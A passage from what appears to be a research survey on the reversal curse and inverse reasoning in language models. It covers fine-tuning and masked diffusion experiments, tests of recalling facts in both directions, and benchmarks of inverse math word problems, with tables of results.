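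The table shows their results on reversed questions for Llama-3.1-8B. The score is the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the response. The articles are 94 Wikipedia pages about events in 2025. The model scored 12.7% on them before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning method | Name-first facts | Description-first facts | Biographies | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
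| Ordinary, with paraphrases in the same order | 0.4% | 7.1% | 0.1% | 39.6% |
| Name-preserving reversal | 12.5% | 8.8% | 1.1% | 42.5% |
| Restoring hidden words | 94.9% | 92.3% | 59.8% | 93.0% |

Pan and colleagues replaced the damaged copy with random tokens to test whether the gain came just from putting varied text in front of the target. Accuracy fell back to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. Training also failed when the copy was undamaged, because the model could restore the sentence by copying it.

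Name-preserving reversal scored 12.5% on name-first facts in Pan and colleagues' test, compared with 89.7% in Golovneva and colleagues' test. Pan and colleagues gave the method only one wording of each fact, which may be part of the reason. The two tests also used different scoring and models.

### Masked diffusion models, and why practice carries over

A masked diffusion model learns by restoring hidden words from the start of its training. *Large Language Diffusion Models* presents LLaDA, a model of this kind with 8 billion weights. For each text, the training program picks a number t at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The model sees what remains on both sides and predicts all the hidden tokens at once. The training loss is the average of

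−(1/t) × Σ log p(hidden token | visible text),

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens, and the factor 1/t makes up for there being fewer of them when t is small. For the sentence about Barrington, some rounds hide the name and leave the film, others hide the film and leave the name, and many hide parts of both. To write an answer, LLaDA starts with an answer made entirely of hidden tokens, fills them in, hides some again (for instance those it is least sure of) and repeats.

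On the famous Chinese poems, LLaDA produced the next line 48.8% of the time and the preceding line 42.4%, a gap of 6.4 points, compared with 48.4 for GPT-4o. LLaDA's gap is smaller mainly because its forward accuracy is 33.9 points lower than GPT-4o's. Its reverse accuracy is only 8.1 points higher. LLaDA also did slightly better in reverse than Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 75.9% forward and 38.0% in reverse. This is notable because LLaDA was trained on far less text. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) acknowledges that LLaDA lagged behind strong autoregressive models in general ability, and presents a considerably better successor of the same size.

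The controlled facts are better evidence. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA without paraphrases on facts about the invented celebrities, it scored 91.3% on reversed name-first facts and 79.0% on reversed description-first facts.

Jeon and colleagues point out that hiding words during training does not fully explain the repair. Training on "____ is the director of A Journey Through Time" teaches the model to find a name to the left of the description, but the reversed question, "The director of A Journey Through Time is ____", has the blank on the right. Something must transfer what the model learned from the first arrangement to the second.

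They explain this with a one-layer diffusion model. Write A for the name, B for the film, and treat each as a single token. The model's score for A at a hidden position is

score(A) = Σ α(k) × Y[A, x(k)],

where the sum runs over the tokens x(k) in the text. Y[A, B] measures how strongly the presence of B supports the answer A, and α(k) is the share of attention that the hidden position gives to token k. In most current models, word position affects the attention shares but not Y. Training with the blank on the left therefore changes an entry that the model will also use when the blank is on the right.

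Suppose there are 100 equally likely names and B receives half of the attention during training. A gradient step of size 1 raises Y[A, B] by 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 and lowers the entry for each other name by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so A gains a lead of 0.5. If B receives 30% of the attention in the reversed question, A leads the other names by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 there. This multiplies A's odds against any other name by e^0.15, or about 1.16, although the model never trained on the reversed question.

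The size of the benefit depends on whether the hidden position still attends to B when B is on the other side. Jeon and colleagues proved that attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated under certain assumptions, which they describe as an idealization. They then tested the theory by training one-layer models on pairs of letters in a single order and changing only how the model represents position. For sequences of ten tokens, they got these results:

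| How the model represents position | Taught order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Added to each token, so that it also affects Y | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| By rotation, as in LLaDA and most current models | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| As a simple penalty or bonus for distance | 99.7% | 99.8% |

All three models learned the taught order almost perfectly, so the differences in the last column are good evidence for the theory. A one-layer left-to-right model scored 0% in reverse. Fine-tuning LLaDA itself on parent–child facts in one order steadily raised the probability of the correct reversed answer, though it stayed below that of the forward answer.

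The theory explains why the model can predict the name from the film whether the film comes before or after the blank. Predicting the film from the name, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of ____", depends on a different entry, Y[B, A], just as forward and reverse facts occupy different blocks in Ma and colleagues' matrix. Diffusion training fills in both entries because it sometimes hides the film and sometimes the name. The one-layer model, at least, must therefore learn the two directions separately to pass the inverse test.

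### One entry or two

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for the same thing in larger models. They compared next-word prediction with Pan and colleagues' masked fine-tuning and with masked language modeling, which hides words and lets the model use the text on both sides, as in the older model BERT. They used four datasets: the 20,000 facts about made-up entities, the comparisons between things like femp and glon, the invented celebrities, and the animals and objects disguised with nonsense words. Each dataset included some facts in both orders, and they tested the models on facts that had appeared in only one order.

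Next-word prediction scored near 0% on reversed questions in all four. Both kinds of masked training did better, including on the disguised animals and objects. For the other three sets, Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated the masked training without ever hiding the source, meaning the item that comes first in the taught order, such as the celebrity's name:

| Dataset | Masked language modeling | Masked fine-tuning | Source never hidden |
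|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up entities | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

(The first two columns aren't a fair contest on the last two rows, where masked language modeling used BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, and masked fine-tuning used the 4-billion-weight Gemma.)

The zeros show that seeing a whole sentence is not enough for reversal, even when the model has to restore the rest of it and has many examples of facts in both orders. On the made-up entities, masked fine-tuning had some success in every setup where training sometimes hid the source. Masked language modeling succeeded consistently only when training hid both the source and the target.

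In a related experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked language model on facts of the form "A > B", hiding A or the relation but never B. The model needed B to work out A, and it learned to use B this way. Yet when they hid B and asked for it in the taught order, the model scored 0%.

The successful models had learned something about the relation between two names, as well as that the names belong together. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model that had only linked the names would complete "glon are more dangerous than ____" with "femp", which would be false. The successful models never did this. They retrieved the source ("femp" in this example) only when the wording made it correct.

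Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity on the two versions of a fact. They recorded the activity at the point where the model supplies the missing item, inside the part of each layer that earlier research had likened to a memory. For two such patterns u and v, the cosine distance is

1 − (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|),

which is 0 if the patterns point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. If a model stored one two-way fact, "A > ____" and "B < ____" might be expected to produce more similar patterns than two unrelated facts. Averaged over 20 facts, the forward and reverse patterns were far apart under both methods. With masked language modeling, a fact was about as far from its reverse as from an unrelated fact.

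Two patterns can be far apart and still differ in a regular way. In some models, for example, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". To look for a regular step between forward and reverse facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the pattern for each reverse fact from the pattern for its forward fact. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that draws one flat boundary, to distinguish these differences from those between a fact and some other fact. If reversing a fact always shifted the pattern by the same step, the probe could easily separate the two kinds of difference.

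The probe did no better than guessing in some of the most important comparisons. For masked fine-tuning, the step from a fact to its reverse looked like a step to an unrelated fact. For masked language modeling, it looked mainly like a step to another fact about the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that models trained with either method store the two directions as separate entries. They acknowledge that the probe can detect only linear structure, so a systematic nonlinear link between the entries remains possible.

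Another reason for caution is that the two questions have different answers, so the activity just before the answer should differ even if both answers come from a single stored fact. The probe could also miss some linear links. For example, if reversing a fact swapped two halves of the activity pattern, the difference between the two versions would vary from fact to fact and point one way as often as the opposite way, so there would be no constant shift for the probe to detect.

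The choice of probe matters a lot in the small family models that Kim and colleagues trained. In a model that could reverse facts, adding a constant shift to a person's representation identified the person's relatives little or no better than guessing. Reversible matrices, one for each relation, were right more than 95% of the time in the middle layers, and the product of the matrices for "husband" and "mother" also worked for "father". A model that stores facts this way has something much closer to a single two-way fact, though its representations of the two people need not be similar.

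The drop to 0% is therefore the best evidence that the masked models store two entries, and the internal measurements are weaker support. The drop shows that the reverse direction needs its own training, but it doesn't establish how the model stores the result.

### What a pass means after such training

A model trained to restore hidden words has practiced both the forward and the inverse task, even if it read each fact in only one order. Two separate surface mappings, one from name to film and one from film to name, would then pass the test about as often as a single two-way fact. The likelihood ratio for a pass would be close to 1, so passing would barely help distinguish between them. Wang and Sun similarly argue in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that specialized data and masking avoid the problem by requiring less generalization from the model.

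This matters when the inverse test is meant to show that an ability will hold up in situations that training did not cover, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants the right director's name. Training did not cover asking for the last name alone, for example, and doing so reduced a score from 99.0% to 0.3%.

Changing a fact after training is a more direct test. If the model has one two-way fact, a change made in one direction should appear in the other, but if it has two separate entries, the second should stay out of date. Kim and colleagues tried this on their family models. In a model with the matrix structure, changing one fact also changed its reverse and other facts that depended on it. In a model without that structure, the change succeeded but did not carry over to those other facts.

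The same test would suit a model repaired by masked training. An experimenter could teach it that Daphne Barrington directed a different film, then ask who directed that film. The experimenter would have to teach the new fact through ordinary next-word training, with the name first, because training the model to restore hidden words would update both directions at once.

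## Factual questions asked both ways of deployed models

Outsiders rarely know how often a deployed model's training text stated a fact, or in what order. If a model can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, one reason may be that few people have written sentences that mention her before him.

Suppose one in twenty sentences about a star and the star's mother puts the mother first. If the training text mentions the pair 2,000 times, about 100 sentences have the rarer order, which may be plenty. If it mentions them only ten times, the chance that all ten put the star first is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the problem persists even with trillions of words of training text because of Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and most are rare.

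If a model stored each fact once for use in both directions, the order in which sentences state the fact would matter little. So if frequency explains a gap, the model must have learned the two directions at least partly separately, as models did in the fine-tuning experiments. But the size of the gap then depends on how much more often the text states facts in one order than in the other. The absence of a gap is also hard to interpret. Berglund and colleagues note that useful facts probably occur in both orders in a large training set, which could hide a model's inability to reverse them.

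### A thousand celebrities and their parents

In 2023 Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their parents. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent, and it succeeded 33% of the time.

The 79% and 33% figures cover different sets of questions, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the directional gap. The 79% matches 1,573 out of 2,000 pairs, with two parents for each celebrity. The 33% is GPT-4's inverse accuracy on only the 1,573 pairs it had already answered correctly in the forward direction. Nobody asked the reversed question about the other 427. Depending on how many of those GPT-4 would have answered correctly, its inverse accuracy on all 2,000 pairs could be from 26% to 47%, and the gap from about 31 to 53 percentage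 points.

Keeping only the pairs with a correct forward answer also creates a gap. A model that was right 79% of the time in each direction, with unrelated errors, would score 100% forward and 79% in reverse on those pairs. The actual reverse score was 33%, so selection can't account for most of the gap.

If anything, the scoring favored the reversed questions. Since a parent may have several children, the experimenters asked each question ten times and counted at least one correct answer as a success. Their chart shows a lower figure, 28%, which is apparently the average over single attempts.

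Some of the failures may have been refusals. The prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" if it didn't know, and its only example of that answer was about a little-known woman, Kathy Pratt. Most of the reversed questions were also about little-known people. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reproduces GPT-4's reply to the question about Pfeiffer's son, "I'm sorry, I don't have that information", which could indicate ignorance or a refusal.

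Berglund and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Meta's Llama-1 base models, which had no training in following instructions or declining requests. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child, so learned refusals can't be the whole explanation. One weakness of this check is that the score was the probability the model gave to the correct completion, so any probability given to a celebrity's brother or sister presumably lowered the score. The check also doesn't address the frequency problem. Berglund and colleagues say that the celebrity test is not a direct test of the reversal curse, because they don't know what the models' training data contained.

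The order of the sentences may matter, but so may how well known each name is. In a forum discussion of the result, *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse*, one reader points out that "Tom Cruise" leads straight to one famous man, while someone given "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" has to consider every woman of that name, and then their children, before noticing that one of the children is famous. Another reader expects people to show the opposite gap from GPT-4, because many who would recognize Pfeiffer's name could not recall it unprompted.

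The thread also suggests repeating the test with minor celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents', because a shared surname gives away half of the answer. The reversed question should go in a separate conversation, since otherwise the first answer puts the fact in the prompt.

### Which of the two people is better known

Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, compared the directions without making models produce a name. They took facts about parents and children from Wikidata and gave four small open models a parent p and a list of possible children. One method scores each child c by the probability of the parent's name after "c's parent is". The other uses the probability of the child's name after "p's child is" and corrects for some names being likely in any sentence.

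In a consistent model, the two methods would agree. By Bayes' rule,

P(p | c) = P(p) × P(c | p) ÷ P(c),

and P(p) is the same for every child on the list. Ranking the children by P(p | c) should therefore give the same order as ranking them by P(c | p) ÷ P(c), which is the corrected score. A difference means either that the model's two sets of probabilities don't fit together or that the correction is inaccurate.

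Seo and Lim averaged the models' scores for 512 parents, each with a list of 64 names that included a right answer:

| Wrong names on the list | Scored from child to parent | Scored from parent to child, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 87.9% | 73.4% |
| Similar in spelling | 71.3% | 55.9% |

Tuning the correction on other questions raised the second column by less than two points. The correction can fail, as it did for the Mexican actress Susana Dosamantes, whose daughter is the singer Paulina Rubio. When scoring from parent to child, the models chose Diego Luna, whose name is generally more probable than Rubio's. With the correction, they chose Odiseo Bichir, whose name is less probable than hers. When scoring from child to parent, they chose Rubio.

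All the children in this collection have English Wikipedia articles, so they tend to be the better-known member of each pair. When Seo and Lim gathered facts in which the parent was the notable one, the better direction switched. The models therefore have no general preference for going from child to parent. They do better going from the better-known person to the other, as one would expect if most texts about a pair start with the person the text is about. (It would also happen if famous names simply made better cues.)

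### Facts that models store but fail to recall

The largest recent test uses facts for which at least one likely training text is known. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and defined the direction of each question by the order in which the article mentions the two names. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money mentions the band before its bassist, Bobby Paterson. The direct question asks which bassist helped form Love and Money, and the reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. Mentioning Friends Again makes the answer unique. They used web searches to remove questions with several answers.

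They wanted to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it has but can't reach. For each question q, they collected eight answers and computed

g(q) = correct answers ÷ (correct + incorrect answers).

A model "encodes" a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the article's text up to the missing name. One task is to continue the text, and the other is to answer a question about it. The model "knows" the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four questions asked without that text, two direct and two reverse. Results for five of the 13 models were:

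| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |

The drop from the first column to the second partly reflects the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests with a long passage to help it, but as known only if it passes four tests without a passage. The passage may also let a model infer a name it hasn't stored, although the selection excluded names that seemed easy to guess. Still, if a model can complete the sentence about Paterson but fails a plain question about him, the failure isn't due to a missing fact.

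Part of the difficulty comes from the direction of the question. Without reasoning, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones about facts it had encoded, a gap of about 9 points. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. Popularity made a bigger difference, at least for Gemini 3 Pro. It encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages and could directly recall 84.6% of those. It encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth but could directly recall only 63.3% of those.

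Counting only encoded facts favors the direct questions, because the encoding tasks ask for the same name as the direct questions do. The selection in the celebrity test was similar, but here Calderon and colleagues checked its effect. Reverse questions were still substantially harder when the researchers included every fact, and also when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

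The reverse disadvantage disappeared when the questions offered four options. Nine models then did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. Multiple choice can't establish this, because a model could check each listed band in the forward direction, as with the invented celebrities. Seo and Lim's better method makes this check explicitly, going from each candidate child to the parent.

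### Reasoning before answering

Letting GPT-5 reason first raised its score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues considered whether reasoning helped only by producing more varied answers, one of which might be right. More variety would not explain why correct answers became more consistent in the models trained to reason. Reasoning also recovered 40–65% of the facts that these models had encoded but not known, and at most about 20% of those they had not encoded.

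Calderon and colleagues infer that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored. A model would also produce the same results on reverse questions if it tested candidate answers in the forward direction, as Chaudhry and colleagues think theirs did, because that method also fails on facts the model has not encoded.

The benefit of reasoning depends on the model. Asking the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not narrow their directional gap. With reasoning, the three larger ones were more likely to give at least one correct answer in eight, but less likely to be consistently correct. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning helped models recall simple facts they could hardly reach otherwise, but that inventing a fact while reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language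 Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning by default when recalling facts, and that training can improve how they reason.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the strongest models, and there appears to be no published test of factual recall in both directions on the stronger models released since. GPT-4's 33% result dates from 2023 and was obtained without extended reasoning, so it is not a substitute for testing current models.

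### Reading a relation from a sentence

Efeoglu and Paschke supplied the fact in the prompt, so any gap in their results must come from how the models read the question. They tested five small open models on 5,457 sentences from two collections, FewRel and TekGen. Each question offered the correct relation, its inverse and an unrelated relation as options. The collections label one name in each sentence the "head" and the other the "tail", and the questions went in both directions. The score, macro-F1, combines missed and false answers for each relation and then averages over relations, so common relations don't dominate.

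These are the scores with the original names and no definitions of the relations:

| Model | FewRel, head to tail | FewRel, tail to head | TekGen, head to tail | TekGen, tail to head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7% | 67.3% | 21.1% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 27.6% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 36.6% | 47.7% | 38.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 2.7% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.3% | 2.0% | 7.5% | 5.9% |

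On TekGen, Llama did better from tail to head and Flan-T5 from head to tail. On FewRel, Flan-T5 did better from tail to head. Adding definitions to the options reversed Llama's result on TekGen, making it slightly better from head to tail, and raised Qwen2.5's tail-to-head score on FewRel from 2.7% to 69.6%.

Efeoglu and Paschke also replaced the names with invented ones, or masked them as XXX and YYY. If familiar names helped models find the answer, masking should lower the scores, and it often did. But with definitions on FewRel, masking raised Flan-T5's head-to-tail score from 40.2% to 49.3% and lowered its tail-to-head score from 48.5% to 35.4%, so head-to-tail became the higher-scoring direction. The invented names are a less reliable control because the software left some real names in place, as in "Devin Rodriguez and his son Aage", and nobody checked whether the new sentences still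 made sense.

A single bias toward one direction can't explain this pattern. Large gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the averages. On TekGen with the original names, the mean scores for relation pairs were 56.4 from head to tail and 54.6 from tail to head, a statistically insignificant difference. Yet for a given model, relation pair and prompt, the two directions differed by 43 points on average.

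The lowest scores may come from an ambiguity in the questions. For the sentence about the Bohrs, the answer key gives "child" as the relation from Aage to Niels, meaning that Aage is Niels's child. But the definition supplied with "child" is that the subject has the object as a child. If Aage is the subject, "child" would make Niels his son, so the correct option would be "father", which the key counts as wrong. A model that always read such relations this way would score near zero in both directions, as Qwen2.5 and Mistral did on FewRel without definitions. Answers that the scoring program couldn't parse might also produce near-zero scores. Such a score is therefore weak evidence that a model confuses a relation with its inverse, because a model must tell the two apart to choose the inverse every time.

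## Mathematics benchmarks: recovering a missing number or premise from the answer

An inverse school word problem is harder to misread than a question about which man is whose "child", because its answer is a number from the original text. The prompt also contains every fact the solver needs. If a model still does worse on the inverse problem, it presumably has trouble either with undoing the calculation or with how the problem is presented.

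### Blanking the second number

Deb and colleagues inverted problems with a simple program that blanks the second number in the text and adds the original answer at the end. In the bakery problem, it would blank the 12 rolls per tray. The program converted 1,272 of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K; in the other 47, it found no second number to blank. It also converted all 1,000 problems in SVAMP and all 600 in MultiArith, two other collections of school problems.

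In one GSM8K problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses. The first costs $5, and every second glass costs 60% of that price. Eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3 come to $64. The inverse problem includes the $64 total but leaves out the 60. The solver has to subtract the $40 for the full-price glasses from $64, divide the remaining $24 by 8, and work out what percentage $3 is of $5.

Deb and colleagues gave four models eight worked examples for each direction, with the reasoning written out:

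| Collection and direction | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | PaLM-2 | LLaMa-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, forward | 92.8% | 58.4% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K, inverse | 38.6% | 10.8% | 15.2% | 6.8% |
| SVAMP, forward | 90.5% | 79.1% | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| SVAMP, inverse | 43.9% | 20.4% | 11.2% | 20.3% |
| MultiArith, forward | 97.8% | 97.0% | 95.7% | 89.2% |
| MultiArith, inverse | 54.8% | 14.5% | 6.3% | 11.0% |

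(GPT-4's forward scores on SVAMP and MultiArith come from another group's paper, so those two gaps may partly reflect different prompts.)

The MultiArith results are the most striking because the problems are so easy. In one, Lana picks 36 tulips and 37 roses, uses 70 of the flowers and has 3 left over. Google's PaLM-2 solved 95.7% of such problems forward but only 6.3% in reverse. We would expect this gap from a model with only a surface mapping.

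Each inverse problem is supposed to have exactly one solution. Deb and colleagues checked 50 GSM8K inverses that their strongest model had got wrong, and found none where the blank could take several values. In ten of the 50, a reader could fill in the blank without using the answer. For example, if Carla dresses 3/4 of her octuplets in purple and the rest in blue, the fraction in blue must be 1/4. An inability to work backward can't explain the model's errors on these ten.

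They describe no such check for SVAMP, and the SVAMP problem they print as an example doesn't have a unique solution. A bus carries 28 children. At a stop, some children get on (the number is blanked out) and others get off, leaving 30 on board. The original question was how many more got on than got off, and the answer is 2. But 30 − 28 is 2 however many children got on, so the blank could be 2, 50 or the 82 in the answer key. If many SVAMP problems are like this, the inverse scores on that collection are too low.

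### The same problem with an x in it

The blanked problems are also confusing to read, because the only question in the text about Kylar asks what he has to pay, not what percentage is missing. To measure the effect of this wording, Deb and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 Turbo how to restate a problem before solving it, either in ordinary words or with an x. The table applies the three wordings to Kylar's glasses and gives the model's accuracy with each:

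| Wording | Kylar's problem | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Every second glass costs ___% of the price. What does Kylar pay for 16? Answer: 64 | 10.8% | 20.4% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary words | Every second glass costs some percentage of the price. Kylar pays $64 for 16. Find the percentage. | 19.7% | 32.6% | 40.5% |
| With an x | Every second glass costs x% of the price. Kylar pays $64 for 16. Find the value of x. | 36.1% | 37.8% | 71.7% |

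The last version leads directly to the equation 40 + 0.4x = 64, which gives x = 60. GPT-3.5 restated the problems itself, and all three versions came with eight worked examples, so the model must already have had much of the ability it failed to show on the blanked problems.

Ranaldi and Pucci (2025), in *Exploring Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also found that restating helps. They replaced a number with an x but left the original question in place. GPT-3.5 scored 33.8% on GSM8K and 18.4% on MultiArith in this form. When the prompt included five examples of how to paraphrase the problem, it scored 56.7% and 41.9%. GPT-3.5 therefore found the restated MultiArith problems harder than the restated GSM8K problems, whereas in Deb and colleagues' test it found them much easier. Details of the prompt can evidently change a score on inverse problems by 20 or 30 points.

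Deb and colleagues also tried two methods in which the model writes a program. In the first, it writes ordinary Python, which can only calculate unknown quantities from known ones, so the model has to invert the problem before writing the code. In the second, it writes the relation as the story gives it, with x for the missing number, and calls an equation solver to find x. Both methods used the version with an x and four worked examples. The first scored 21.4% on GSM8K and 55.5% on MultiArith, and the second scored 48.7% and 84.5%. GPT-3.5 could often state the right relation but not invert it.

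These results allow a rough division of GPT-3.5's directional gap, in percentage points:

| | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with the blank | 47.6 | 58.7 | 82.5 |
| Closed by restating in ordinary words | 8.9 | 12.2 | 26.0 |
| Closed by using an x instead | 16.4 | 5.2 | 31.2 |
| Closed by writing an equation for a solver | 12.6 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Still open | 9.7 | 28.0 | 12.5 |

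How much of the gap was due to form depends on whether using an x counts as only a change of form. If it does, form explains about half of the gap on GSM8K and about 70% on MultiArith. But naming the unknown is the first step of algebra, so one could argue that a model that needs a prompt to do it lacks part of the inverse method. The ordinary wording removes the confusing question without giving that help, and on that basis form explains about a fifth of the gap on GSM8K and about a third on MultiArith.

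The division is only approximate. The solver also prevents arithmetic slips, which would help in the forward direction too, and Deb and colleagues didn't try restating the forward problems. SVAMP has the largest remainder, perhaps because of blanks that nobody could fill. These comparisons cover only GPT-3.5, so we don't know how much of GPT-4's 54-point gap on GSM8K came from the wording.

### Checking one direction with the other

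Deb and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was better at checking a value for the blank than at finding it. They gave it problems with the blank filled in, along with the original answers, and asked whether the two matched. It accepted 75.9% of the right values and rejected 92.6% of the wrong ones. The rejection rate may overstate how well it would catch real mistakes, because the wrong values were 2 to 10 times the right one.

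They used this check to choose among nine attempts at each inverse problem, three by each of three methods. The share of attempts that gave a value served as its prior probability, and Bayes' rule updated this with the result of the check. If three of the nine attempts give 60 for Kylar's percentage, the prior is 1/3. With the rates above, passing the check raises the probability to

(0.759 × 1/3) ÷ (0.759 × 1/3 + 0.074 × 2/3) ≈ 0.84,

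and failing it lowers the probability to about 0.11. This method solved 65.3% of the GSM8K inverses, compared with 58.3% for a simple majority vote among the nine attempts. The 65.3% is even higher than GPT-3.5's forward score of 58.4%, but the forward score comes from a single attempt. As with other forms of guess-and-check, the improvement from checking tells us about the model's forward ability.

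*Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used inverse problems to check forward answers. In one example, three consecutive odd numbers add up to 69, and the question asks for the smallest. The right answer is 21, but a model gave 23 in 24 of 40 attempts and 21 in the other 16, so a majority vote would choose 23. The method then replaces the 69 with x and asks the model to find x, first assuming that the answer is 21 and then that it is 23. The model found x = 69 from 21 all ten times and x = 75 from 23 all ten times, so only 21 gave back the number in the original problem.

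For each candidate answer A, the method combines its share of the forward votes, F(A), with its share of the successful backward attempts, B(A):

score(A) = √(F(A) × B(A)).

Here 21 scores √(0.4 × 1), or about 0.63, and 23 scores almost zero. Across six collections of problems, this scoring raised GPT-3.5's average forward accuracy from 85.5% with majority voting to 86.6%, and GPT-4's from 91.1% to 91.4%. The gains are small, partly because no check can help when none of the attempts is right. With a different style of prompt, GPT-3.5 got 505 problems wrong by majority vote, and in 211 of these it had never produced the right answer. Adding the backward check reduced the failures to 451.

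These 2023 models could therefore solve inverse problems well enough to correct some of their own forward mistakes. It probably helped that Jiang and colleagues marked the missing number with an x and ended each problem by asking for its value. The inverse can also be the easier direction. In the odd-number example, finding the smallest number from the sum takes some algebra, but the inverse only requires adding 21, 23 and 25.

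### Leaving out a premise or the whole question

Unlike a missing number, which has one correct value, a missing premise can be filled in correctly in many ways. In a smaller test with 100 GSM8K problems, Deb and colleagues removed a whole phrase from each problem and asked GPT-3.5 for one that would make the given answer correct. They judged the results by hand.

In one problem, a football team plays 22 games, and the question asks how many it won. GPT-3.5 was given the answer, 15, and had to supply a missing phrase, which was that the team won 8 more games than it lost. It wrote "They won 15 games". This only states the answer as a premise, but Deb and colleagues counted it as correct. With plain step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 22%, and 14 of those 22 successes were of this kind. When it first guessed a phrase containing an x and then restated the problem, it scored 37%, and only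 6 of the successes were of this kind. Excluding these cases, the number of problems solved rose from 8 to 31, a much larger improvement than the difference between the two scores. Accuracy on the forward versions was 80%.

Ranaldi and Pucci went further and removed the question itself. One of their problems describes a 60-mile bike trip on which Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. Given this description and the answer, 25, the model has to work out that the question was how far Henry rode between the two stops.

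Ranaldi and Pucci scored the model's questions by how similar they were in meaning to the originals. This method has a weakness, because "How many miles did Henry travel before his second stop?" is very similar to the right question, but its answer is 45. They acknowledge this, but report that using GPT-4 as the judge gave much the same results.

A bigger problem is that some tests supplied a full worked solution as the answer, ending with a sentence such as "He traveled 25 miles between his first and second stops", which practically repeats the question. On a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4's similarity score was 62.8 when it had only the answer and 90.2 when it had a worked solution. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 92.5 with solutions written by GPT-4, 85.4 with its own and 75.6 with those of Llama-2-70B. The same model recovered the question within each comparison, so these scores partly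 measure how much of the question the solution reveals.

The reverse question answering test of Balepur and colleagues also removes the description. Models did badly when the answer was a number, but a model can fail this way without having difficulty working backward. For example, GPT-4 wrote a faulty question about prime numbers because it got a sum wrong, and solving the question before submitting it would have exposed the mistake.

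### Results on newer models

The largest recent comparison builds the rewording into the test. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, masked a randomly chosen number in each problem and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite the result as a natural question. Gemini then tried to solve the new problem. Zhao and colleagues kept it only if Gemini found a unique solution that matched the masked number and the text didn't give that number away. They tested 20 open models on six collections of problems, with ten attempts at each problem. These are the results for six of the models, with accuracy on the original problems before the slash and on the reversed ones after it:

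| Collection | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 57.4 / 42.9 | 86.5 / 81.8 | 96.4 / 95.6 | 95.0 / 96.1 | 96.6 / 96.5 | 84.1 / 84.7 |
| MATH-500 | 29.3 / 29.9 | 50.4 / 54.1 | 65.1 / 67.9 | 79.0 / 75.5 | 69.0 / 74.2 | 62.2 / 64.5 |
| AgentCoMa | 32.4 / 24.9 | 46.8 / 42.5 | 61.0 / 54.3 | 59.8 / 56.1 | 75.0 / 60.5 | 74.9 / 61.9 |
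| AIME 2024 | 0.4 / 4.3 | 8.2 / 4.3 | 12.1 / 18.2 | 25.0 / 26.8 | 56.8 / 37.5 | 40.0 / 31.8 |
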